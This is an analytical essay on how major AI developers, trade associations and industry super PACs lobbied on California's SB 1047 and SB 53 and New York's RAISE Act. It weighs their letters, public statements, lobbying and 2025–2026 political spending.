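In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, a leading model whose weights it kept private. Meta can monitor how people use Muse Spark, add safeguards after release or switch it off, so it can't claim to lack control over the model as it did with Llama. Its objections to unclear standards and inconsistent state laws apply equally to a closed model. The open-weight argument still applies to any model whose weights Meta publishes, though Meta has much less to object to in SB 53 than it had in SB 1047.

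Muse Spark also weakens the prediction in Sherman's letter that liability would push developers to close their models. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 contained no such liability, but Meta closed its leading model anyway. Liability might still have made Meta close its models sooner, or close more of them.

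## How Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI responded

Google, Microsoft and Amazon said much less in public about the California bills than OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta did. Google and Microsoft wrote to lawmakers about SB 1047, but trade associations made most of the industry's public case against both bills. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed SB 1047, unlike the other large developers.

### What the companies said in their own names

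Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging tech policy, wrote to Assembly members and Newsom's administration in June 2024. According to Korte and Gardiner's summary of her letter, she argued that SB 1047 would unintentionally undercut innovation while doing little about known risks and harms. The Markup quoted Google's claim that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Neither they nor The Markup reported which changes Google wanted or whether any would have won its support.

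If "known" harms are ones that have already happened, such as deepfakes, Google's criticism was accurate but irrelevant, because Wiener wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes that hadn't happened yet.

Microsoft also sent lawmakers a lengthy letter. The Markup counted the company among the bill's opponents but quoted nothing from the letter, so Microsoft's specific objections are unclear. Its subsidiary GitHub hosted a town hall with Wiener where defenders of open-source software criticized the bill, but that doesn't mean GitHub opposed it. The Markup did not mention a letter from Amazon.

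Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, which gave them a reason to dislike SB 1047 that OpenAI and Anthropic lacked. The June 2024 version would have required cloud providers to check the identity of very large customers and assess whether those customers meant to train a covered model. Providers would also have had to log the customers' internet addresses, keep the records for seven years and be able to shut the training down.

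The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed supporters and opponents of SB 1047 in June 2024 and of SB 53 in September 2025. None of the four companies appears in either year's lists. This is weak evidence of what they thought, since Google is missing from the 2024 lists even though it sent its letter criticizing SB 1047 that same month. The companies' absence from the 2025 lists shows only that the committee had no registered position from them on SB 53.

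A company can also work against a bill while officially neutral. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) reported that Google had organized opposition to a California privacy bill behind the scenes. Sean McMorris of California Common Cause, a group that campaigns for open government, said such tactics were legal but showed how money sways policy. Google's absence from the list therefore doesn't necessarily mean it was indifferent to SB 53, though the episode doesn't show that it organized opposition to that bill too.

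### How trade associations argued against SB 1047

Trade associations write letters, testify and lobby with their members' money, and legislators can't easily tell whether a letter reflects the views of every member or of a few. Google, Amazon and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). Google and Amazon have also backed the Chamber of Progress, and Microsoft is a longtime member of BSA, which lobbies for makers of business software.

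The Chamber of Progress, which Google and Amazon helped to fund, opposed SB 1047 early. In the group's letter, O'Boyle (2024) praised the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but warned that the rest of the bill threatened advances such as treatments for Alzheimer's disease. By June the group was also arguing that the bill would entrench the largest developers and leave fewer new competitors. That argument could be correct, but it is odd coming from this group, since Google and Amazon would have been among the beneficiaries and companies don't usually pay to stop a law that protects them from competition.

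An early version of SB 1047 exempted developers from most duties if, before training a model, they could give reasonable assurance that it would not have hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of associations, called this rule a "catch-22" because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

The committee quoted this objection and then removed the exemption, though CalChamber probably wanted a different change. Every developer of a covered model now had to write a safety framework and assess the model's risks, including those that might have qualified for the exemption.

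The coalition also shared Meta's worry about liability and the AI Alliance's preference for regulating uses of AI. After Wiener's August amendments, it accepted in a letter of 23 August 2024 (CCIA, 2024) that legislators had dealt with some concerns, such as the penalty of perjury, but said they had failed to address "the vast majority" of the main ones. Two days earlier, Anthropic (2024) had told Newsom that the same amendments had substantially improved the bill.

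When the bill reached Newsom, the coalition asked him to veto it in a letter also published by CCIA (2024). The coalition argued that no amendment could fix a bill that was broken "at its core", and quoted Newsom's own warning, from a symposium that May, about the danger of chasing "a shiny object". It also called the checks on cloud customers "industry-killing", which was surely an exaggeration. The committee later put the penalty for a cloud company's first violation at $50,000, a trivial sum for Amazon or Microsoft, though the checks might have cost them more in lost customers than in fines.

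A year later, several of these groups registered a milder position on SB 53:

| Association | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CalChamber | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
| CCIA | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
| TechNet | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress | Oppose | Oppose |
| BSA | Oppose unless amended | Oppose (listed as "Business Software Association") |

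If the "Business Software Association" is BSA, as seems likely, then BSA moved in the opposite direction to CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet. It had spoken for "the enterprise software sector" on SB 1047 (BSA, 2024). The change is surprising because SB 53 required much less than SB 1047. It may reflect an earlier draft of the bill or a clerical error.

CalChamber and its allies had taken an "oppose unless amended" position by July 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They kept that position in September, after legislators narrowed the bill.

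### The trade groups' letter on SB 53

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet set out their remaining requests in a joint letter, and the committee reprinted most of it in its September analysis. They repeatedly cited the report by Newsom's experts, a sensible tactic because Newsom would decide whether to sign the bill. The report supports some of their requests much better than others.

The groups wanted the law to cover models according to their risk, regardless of the developer's revenue. They quoted the experts' view that thresholds based on a developer's size are "generally undesirable", because a small company such as DeepSeek can build a powerful model, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. The quotation is fair, since the experts did advise against the kind of threshold SB 53 uses.

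But SB 53 would not have covered DeepSeek even without the revenue threshold, because DeepSeek's latest models fell below the separate threshold for computing power. The groups also wrote as if the bill exempted smaller developers entirely, when it gives them lighter duties.

They next asked that a developer's duties not extend to models that unaffiliated parties had "substantially modified". SB 53 requires a developer to report incidents involving "its frontier models", but it's unclear whether that includes an open-weight model that an outsider has retrained. A clarification would have helped Meta most, but it would have needed to define "substantially", since otherwise a developer could avoid reporting an incident by pointing to a minor change.

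The groups objected to requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of the risks from models they use internally. They warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries, and quoted the experts' advice to disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully.

The risk of theft is real, but the quotation doesn't apply to this rule because the experts were discussing what to tell the public and when, whereas these summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. The bill also required the office to limit access to staff who needed the information, and it let a developer propose a different reasonable schedule.

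The groups also disliked having to justify redactions in published documents, and preferred a rule that never required developers to disclose confidential information. That rule would save work, but without some account of what a company removed and why, readers can't tell whether it was protecting a trade secret or hiding an embarrassing test result.

The letter's weakest argument was about whistleblowers. The groups preferred the clear standard in existing law, which protects employees who report illegal conduct. They thought SB 53's test, "specific and substantial danger", was too subjective for research, where people often disagree about what is risky.

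That concern is reasonable, but the groups did not quote the passage in which the experts pointed out that breaching a safety policy may not be illegal and suggested that legislators consider protecting a wider range of reports.

The existing laws they named don't fill the gap either. They described one section of the Labor Code as covering unsafe working conditions, which would not protect an employee worried that a model could help outsiders build a weapon. They also said the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report dangers to public safety, but its whistleblower provision covers reports of fraud, mainly against shareholders.

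Finally, the groups complained that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error, and that it might not know all the facts within the 15 days allowed for reporting an incident. But $1 million was the maximum, and the fine depended on how serious the violation was. An incident report needed only the date, the reason the incident qualified, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, and the developer could amend it later. The request to penalize only material failures was more persuasive, because filing a form late is much less serious than concealing an accident.

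The law that Newsom signed kept the revenue threshold, the whistleblower protections and the quarterly summaries.

Anthropic and OpenAI both differed from the associations. Anthropic urged legislators to pass SB 53 and praised its focus on large companies. OpenAI had asked California to recognize federal and European commitments, which the associations did not request in the passages the committee reprinted. Google and Amazon had interests on both sides. They belonged to CCIA, but The Nation had reported in 2024 that they had invested $6 billion in Anthropic. Their membership and investment are not enough to establish what they wanted from the bill.

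### Musk's endorsement of SB 1047

On 26 August 2024, five days after OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Musk wrote on X that "California should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill". He said this was a tough call that would upset some people, but that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years and that governments should regulate AI like any other technology that might endanger the public. The Assembly passed the bill two days later, according to the timeline in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

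Musk's explanation fits much of what he had done before. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 partly out of concern about AI safety, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. But he founded xAI that same year and began building very large models himself.

Musk may have supported SB 1047 to hurt OpenAI. He had filed a new lawsuit against the company three weeks earlier, and a developer trying to catch up can benefit from a law that slows the leaders. But SB 1047 would have applied to xAI too once it trained a large enough model. xAI would also have had more work to do to comply, because OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety frameworks, while xAI did not publish a draft of one until February 2025.

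People around Musk may also have influenced him. Fortune (2024) named Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, among the bill's proponents. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm was one of the bill's sponsors. He might have persuaded Musk, or Musk might have chosen him as an adviser because they already agreed. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that two weeks after Musk's post, xAI's head of legal, Rob Keele, signed a statement supporting the bill. The statement said it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test whether their models could cause severe harm.

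Musk probably supported SB 1047 at least partly for the reason he gave, since he had held that view long before xAI existed and the bill would have burdened his own company. His rivalry with OpenAI may have made the decision easier.

### xAI's later positions

A year later, xAI was not on the committee's list of SB 53's supporters, although the bill demanded less than SB 1047, which Musk had endorsed. On 31 July 2025, xAI announced on X that it supported AI safety and would sign the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, which covers catastrophic risk. It did not accept the rest of the Code. It described other parts of the AI Act and the Code as "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions as overreach.

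xAI has also challenged state AI laws in court. On 29 December 2025, it sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they use to train generative AI. It argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and violate its right to free speech. In April 2026, it sued Colorado over a law on discrimination by AI systems.

Neither lawsuit challenged SB 53, so they don't contradict Musk's support for rules on catastrophic risk. The arguments against AB 2013 could still apply to SB 53, which also requires developers to publish information they may want to keep private. A trade secrets claim would be harder to win against SB 53, because the law lets developers redact trade secrets. Redaction wouldn't resolve the free speech claim, which doesn't depend on the information being secret.

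## Company positions on New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, almost a month before Wiener rewrote SB 53 as a transparency bill. Companies that disliked the New York bill could ask Governor Hochul to veto or soften it, but they could not yet cite a milder law in another state. By December, California had enacted the milder SB 53, and AI companies were urging Hochul to copy it.

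### Clark's criticism and Bores's reply

The day after the vote, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark criticized the bill on X. He wrote that Anthropic had given feedback on it and that the text had improved, but he listed several remaining concerns:

- Some key definitions were so broad or unclear that developers would struggle to know how to comply.
- If the state thought a developer's safety framework fell short, the developer might get no chance to correct it before enforcement began.
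- The definition of a safety incident was extremely broad and the 72-hour deadline very short, so developers might file many unnecessary reports and be distracted from real problems.
- The state could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor, technical violations, which Clark called "a real risk to smaller companies".

Anthropic took no formal position on the RAISE Act. Zeff (2025) reported in *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* that it had not reached one, and Clark did not ask Hochul to veto or sign the bill. He wrote that state bills should focus narrowly on transparency and that a single national rule would be ideal.

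Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, replied that parts of Clark's thread were misleading or inflammatory. He wrote that the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and that courts typically reserve maximum fines for severe violations. He added that financial companies already had to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, and that his bill required only a short initial report. He thought a guaranteed chance to fix violations before any penalty would make enforcement ineffective. Gounardes told Zeff that Anthropic's criticism "misses the mark".

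Bores was mostly right about startups. Very few companies spend $100 million on training, and those that do are not small in the ordinary sense, but some have little or no revenue. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gave Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence as a likely example. A $10 million fine would hurt a company like that far more than it would hurt Google.

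Clark and Bores could both be right about the size of the fines, because Clark described what the bill allowed and Bores predicted what courts would impose.

Clark's complaint about incident reports was stronger. The June bill required a report when an event gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. A bank can usually tell when someone has broken into its network, but it's much harder to judge whether a model's odd behavior has made a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic had also objected to a 72-hour deadline in SB 1047 a year earlier, so the complaint predated the New York bill. Still, a short initial report takes little work, and some false alarms are unavoidable if a state wants early warnings.

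Companies had also commented in private. Bores told Transformer that he had sent the leading AI companies an early draft in autumn 2024 and another that December, and that some groups had engaged very substantively. He complained mainly about Californian venture capital groups, which he said had declined to suggest edits and then spent money to kill the bill.

### What OpenAI, Google and Meta told Albany

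OpenAI, Google and Meta did not respond when Zeff asked about the bill in June. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported in December that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had concentrated their New York lobbying money on bills like the RAISE Act. The spending indicates that both companies cared about the outcome, but it doesn't show which changes they wanted.

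OpenAI seems not to have published a letter on the June bill like the one it wrote against SB 1047. In December, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that unnamed "AI companies and startups" were urging major changes and suggesting that the bill follow SB 53 more closely. OpenAI, Google and Meta may well have been among them, but that is a guess, and the article doesn't support attributing a specific request to any of the three.

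Few opponents wrote to legislators. According to the San Francisco Public Press, 73 of the 79 letters legislators received supported the bill.

In August 2025 the sponsors argued in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (2025) that the RAISE Act should be signed because developers such as Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had shown it to be feasible by committing to the EU Code of Practice. This was a good argument about most of the bill's safety duties, which resembled those in the Code's safety chapter. But a company can accept those duties in Europe and still object to fines of $30 million or to a separate set of definitions in New York. The argument also did not apply to Meta, which had refused to sign the Code.

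Trade associations opposed the bill much more openly. The Chamber of Progress, which Google and Amazon have backed, asked Hochul for a veto and said the bill would "be an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. It also called the bill rushed, although Transformer had been covering it since January. CCIA, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, also asked for a veto. In November, Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) named the trade association NetChoice and the American Innovators Network among the groups pressing her to reject the bill.

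Among these groups, the American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, ran the largest campaign that Transformer found records of. By October it had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. One contract covered online petitions and recruiting people to "champion responsible AI". The campaign is evidence of what some investors wanted, but only weak evidence of the positions of companies that train frontier models.

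### The AI Alliance's letter and advertisements

The AI Alliance, which campaigns for open-source AI, wrote to the leaders of both chambers two days before the bill passed, calling the duties on frontier developers "unworkable" (AI Alliance, 2025). It argued that the developer of an open-weight model cannot foresee everything other people will do with it. It also argued that the bill would effectively ban the release of large open-source models in New York, and that startups would lose the free models they use.

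The wording of the alliance's letter to New York legislators is a better clue to Meta's view than the alliance's membership list. The letter's main argument was that the bill would make open-source developers "liable for scenarios they cannot prevent". Meta may not have written the letter, but Rob Sherman of Meta had made the same complaint about SB 1047 a year earlier, in nearly the same words.

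Elsewhere in the letter, the alliance weakened that argument by complaining that a developer's responsibility depended on "untested concepts", such as whether the developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the harm. If so, the bill did not hold developers liable for whatever anyone did with their models. The concept is also not untested, since courts ask what a defendant could reasonably have foreseen in ordinary negligence cases. But no court had yet applied it to an open-weight model, so the alliance's worry about uncertainty was fair.

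On 23 November the alliance began running advertisements titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". They warned that the bill would slow down an industry with 400,000 high-tech jobs in New York, but did not indicate that it covered only a few very large developers. Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, used Meta's public library of advertisements to estimate that the campaign cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. That is roughly one cent per person, and the total was a fraction of what the American Innovators Network had spent.

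Field's list of members includes Meta, IBM, Intel, Oracle, Uber, AMD, Databricks and Hugging Face, as well as universities such as New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth and Carnegie Mellon. Field asked them whether they knew they were part of a campaign against the bill, and none commented before publication. Their silence is not evidence of their views, but it makes it hard to treat the advertisements as every member's considered position. Of the seven large developers, Field named only Meta as a member.

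### Tech:NYC and the California text

After Newsom signed SB 53 in September, the industry could ask Hochul for the same text in New York, which she was more likely to grant than a veto. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reports that members of the industry lobbied for this. Julie Samuels, who runs the industry group Tech:NYC, said publicly that Hochul and the sponsors could align New York with a framework California was already putting into practice, and that doing so would create "a national standard, which is what the country needs".

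Samuels had a point that matching laws in two states could act as a national standard in practice, though not in law. A developer that publishes one safety framework to satisfy California and New York is unlikely to write another for the other 48 states. Bores and Gounardes objected that matching laws might also discourage any state from requiring more, and they wanted to treat California's law as the minimum.

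Hochul's opening offer may have gone further than Tech:NYC wanted. Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, cited unnamed sources who said the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's. Tech:NYC declined to comment.

Both sides had helped Hochul raise money for her 2026 re-election campaign. The San Francisco Public Press, citing the New York Times, reported that an event co-hosted by Bores brought in nearly $250,000, and that Samuels and the investor Ron Conway helped her raise donations in San Francisco. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes how super PACs tied to investors in OpenAI were spending heavily against Bores, who was running for Congress. Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations had no effect on the governor's decisions.

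### What Hochul changed

Legislative leaders rejected the near-copy of SB 53 that Hochul sent them in the second week of December, and a veto looked likely for several days. The table shows the two sides' final positions.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's draft, December 2025 | Amended law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | As in the draft |
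| Safety framework | Must contain reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Must describe how the developer "approaches" risks | Must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" risks |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Incidents that have raised the risk but hurt nobody | Reportable | Mostly not reportable | Mostly not reportable |
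| Deadline for reporting | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The sponsors emphasized that they had preserved the 72-hour deadline. Field wrote that Hochul had lengthened it, but *S. 8828*, the New York State Senate bill that amended the act, confirms the sponsors' account. Under the bill, the 72 hours begin when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so a company can't wait until it is certain.

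But the deadline now applies to far fewer events. Gounardes's office wrote the June bill to require developers to report any theft of a model's weights, because a thief could remove the safeguards and use the model to design a weapon. The amended law adopts California's narrower rule, which covers theft only if it leads to death or injury. The San Francisco Public Press described the result as a shift from early warning to documenting disasters afterwards. That slightly overstates the change, since developers must still report a model that deceives them in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, even if no harm follows. But the definition of an incident matters more for early warning than the number of hours allowed, and the sponsors did not get the broader definition they wanted.

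Several of the changes match what companies and their associations had asked for. Clark had complained about large fines and a broad definition of incidents. Hochul cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, and the new definition is much narrower. The AI Alliance had warned of a ban on open-source releases, and the changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. Hochul's explanation also resembled Clark's criticism. She wrote that the June bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The resemblance does not prove that Anthropic persuaded her, because other groups had also called the bill vague.

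S. 8828 copies SB 53's clause letting developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, an option OpenAI had requested in California. But it also requires developers to send the state copies of those reports.

The large developers had less reason to want some of the other changes. The June bill covered certain models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Legislators wanted the law to cover companies like China's DeepSeek. Hochul's draft dropped this provision, and the revenue threshold also exempted well-funded laboratories that had nothing to sell yet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gain nothing when a rival that copies their models has fewer duties than they do. Hochul copied nearly all of the California text, which is probably why her draft included these changes.

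The industry also lost on several points. It did not get a veto or the 15-day deadline. Clark had wanted companies to have a right to correct a violation before being penalized, but the penalty provisions in S. 8828 contain no such right. The amended law still uses a computing threshold, which the AI Alliance had called arbitrary.

New York added burdens that California did not impose. Large developers must pay for the new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the department can write further rules. These developers must also file a statement every two years disclosing their ownership. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, and can be fined $1,000 a day for failing to file. The San Francisco Public Press called the two states' laws nearly indistinguishable in their effect, but a regulator with its own budget and the power to make rules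 could be an important difference.

### Support at the signing

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* (Andrews) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the New York Times they supported it, and that both thought it good for policy that two large states had similar laws. Chris Lehane of OpenAI called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction", but said a single national safety standard set by federal legislation would still be the best way to protect people and support innovation. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Sarah Heck called on Congress to act as well.

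Tech:NYC praised the governor and the alignment with California but did not say it supported the RAISE Act. Andrews reported no statement from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI.

Lehane praised having the same rules in two states, which doesn't show whether OpenAI would have accepted the June version. That version would have given OpenAI a second, stricter set of duties, which is what Lehane had warned Newsom about in August. This suggests that OpenAI disliked the June bill, but without a public statement from the company before December, nobody can show that it changed its position.

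Anthropic's support is more informative, because Clark had stated his objections to the bill in June and Hochul met only some of them. The amended bill kept the 72-hour deadline and gave developers no right to correct a violation, but Anthropic still supported it, so neither point can have been decisive. Anthropic also accepted a regulator with broad power to make rules. It had wanted such a body removed from SB 1047, but when it endorsed SB 53 it asked for regulators who could update the rules. Clark's main objections were probably to the fines, the vague definitions and the more prescriptive duties, all of which Hochul cut back. This was not a reversal, since Anthropic had never formally opposed the June bill.

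Both companies could support the signed version cheaply. They already had to comply with SB 53, and Lapowsky pointed out that repeating its requirements in New York would be largely redundant, apart from giving a second attorney general the power to punish violations. Their praise, like Tech:NYC's, could also help to hold legislators to the deal. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the June version would have taken effect if legislators and the governor had not completed the amendments by 19 March 2026. (Hochul signed them on 27 March, so if that date was right, the stricter law was in force for about a week.)

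The political risk was greater. Eight days before Hochul signed the act, President Trump had issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* listed several ways they might attack the New York law. OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly welcoming a law that the administration might soon try to overturn, which is decent evidence that both companies could accept state rules like California's.

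The companies' statements at the signing are very weak evidence of their views on the provisions that Hochul removed. None of the seven companies appears to have publicly supported the June version, and several trade associations that spoke for some of them had asked for a veto. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that legislators would try to restore the reporting rule he had lost. A company's response to that proposal would be much better evidence of its view of the original RAISE Act.

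## Political spending by Meta, Anthropic and AI industry super PACs

In August 2025, while California legislators were still working on SB 53, Meta set up a super PAC called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California (META California) to help elect candidates to state office. A company spokesperson said that "Sacramento's regulatory environment could stifle innovation, block AI progress" and put the state's lead in technology at risk, according to Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*. The committee would back candidates of either party who supported AI development. It would also favor those who wanted parents, rather than the state, to decide how children use technology, so a candidate could qualify without having an opinion on frontier models.

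Legislators had introduced more than 50 AI-related bills in California that year, including SB 53. A month after launching the committee, Meta called SB 53 a step towards balanced regulation. Meta could accept that disclosure law and still object to other bills, so the committee is good evidence that it disliked the general direction of California's AI policy, but poor evidence that it opposed SB 53.

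### Where Meta's $65 million went

Meta gave META California $20 million in 2025 and put Brian Rice, its vice president of public policy, in charge. In September 2025 it gave $45 million to a second committee, the American Technology Excellence Project. *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* (Freeman, 2026) takes these figures from Politico's review of state and Internal Revenue Service filings. Its headline is misleading because only META California was limited to California. The American Technology Excellence Project could work in several states, and Meta had not disclosed which ones. By the end of 2025 the project had spent just over $329,000, mostly on polling, consultants and lawyers.

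Meta later took back $25 million in unspent donations from super PACs it runs, leaving $40 million of the original $65 million. The American Technology Excellence Project refunded $22 million in July and August 2026, and META California refunded $3 million in August, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026), which cites the New York Times. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and declined to explain them.

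META California spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor. It spent another $2.6 million on five Democratic legislative campaigns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading to the* (2026). Three of those candidates will be new legislators: Andrae Gonzalez and Annalisa Perea in the Assembly, and Scott Sakakihara in the Senate. Most of the $2.6 million went to Sakakihara, a former executive at the data analysis company Palantir.

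Meta also funded California Leads, a much larger operation that did not carry its name. The committee got most of its money from Meta and Google and spent $17 million on legislative races, mainly to help moderate Democrats against more left-wing ones. Google's contribution is the clearest sign of its involvement in the 2026 state elections, but the committee said it wasn't advocating for any particular issue.

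The race for Assembly District 67, in Los Angeles and Orange counties, shows how much influence this money could have. Ada Briceño, a labor leader, had the state Democratic Party's endorsement and was comfortably ahead of her nearest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido, in internal polling. Between 9 April and the primary on 2 June, outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him. Most of it came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Two local cardrooms spent $500,000 to help her. Pulido advanced from the primary and won the seat in November, and Briceño blamed the outside money for her defeat. She may well be right, since few voters know much about state legislative candidates and a few million dollars of advertising can have a large effect. But Airbnb and Larsen had their own reasons for spending, and a labor leader would have worried many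 businesses regardless of her views on AI.

California Leads had a mixed record elsewhere. Several Republicans it backed lost, including two incumbents, Senator Tony Strickland and Assemblymember Greg Wallis.

Outside California, Meta supported both Democrats and Republicans, particularly in states considering AI legislation or a halt to building data centers. One of its committees, Making Our Tomorrow, worked on legislative races in Illinois. The anonymous tracker *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* counted $1.6 million in spending by Making Our Tomorrow and another Meta committee by early March 2026, far less than the $45 million Meta had set aside for other states. The later refunds suggest Meta scaled back its plans.

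### Leading the Future and its donors

Meta made its political donations as a company, but the AI industry's main super PAC, Leading the Future, gets nearly all its money from a few rich individuals. It started in August 2025 with backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to Fortune (2025), the super PAC network planned to spend $100 million supporting AI-friendly politicians of both parties.

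By 31 March 2026 the super PAC had raised $75.5 million. Federal Election Commission (FEC) records in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) list $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the firm's founders, and $12.5 million each from Brockman and his wife, Anna. Andreessen and Horowitz therefore gave about two-thirds of the money and the Brockmans about one-third. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000 through a separate entity.

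Leading the Future passes money to affiliates, which buy the advertisements. Of these, Think Big has mostly spent on Democrats and American Mission on Republicans. A nonprofit called Build American AI runs advertisements about policy and doesn't have to name its donors. In April 2026 the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but the campaign finance project Citation Needed found $80.8 million in disclosed receipts for the network. The difference could be pledges that donors had not yet paid or money that went to Build American AI, and public filings don't show which.

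The network says it supports regulation as long as Congress takes the lead. In 2025 it ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported that the network opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. One candidate it backed, Andy Barr of Kentucky, had said he wanted a federal law to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules.

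### Whether Brockman's money speaks for OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had never given to a super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that it had no employee-funded committee. It said the Brockmans had given in a personal capacity, that OpenAI neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group represented its views.

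The FEC records support the claim about donations, since they list the Brockmans as individuals and show no gift from OpenAI. The claim of distance is harder to accept in full because OpenAI's Chris Lehane was among those who advised on setting up the super PAC. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that people in AI policy circles believed he had also picked Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this. OpenAI said Lehane was consulted at the start but had no current role.

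Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, texted Transformer in May 2026 that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was one of them. He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but he dealt directly with the super PAC's leaders. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI denied funding Build American AI. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. If so, someone inside the network saw little difference between the company and its president, even though OpenAI was trying to keep the two distinct.

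Brockman explained his donations in terms of OpenAI's mission, which made it harder to separate them from the company. He told WIRED that the mission was "bigger than companies, bigger than corporate structures", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. He and his wife had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump.

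Some OpenAI employees disliked the company's connection to Leading the Future. They pressed Lehane about it at a tense meeting in May 2026, and one researcher wrote after the June statement that he disliked much of what he'd heard about the super PAC. The Brockmans later withdrew their pledge to give the group a second $25 million. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that Brockman said the super PAC had become a "distraction" at OpenAI. He seems to have accepted that people would hold the company responsible for his personal giving, regardless of its official statements.

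By summer 2026 the super PAC's positions had also moved closer to OpenAI's. Build American AI endorsed a safety bill in Illinois shortly after OpenAI did, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act. OpenAI might have influenced the change, but both groups may have been responding to the same public mood, and Leading the Future continued to support candidates who opposed strict regulation. Its positions are therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's views than OpenAI's own letters.

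### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, ran for Congress in 2026 in New York's 12th district, which covers much of Manhattan. The seat is safely Democratic, so the primary on 23 June would in effect decide the election. Leading the Future began opposing him in November 2025, while Hochul was still deciding whether to sign his bill.

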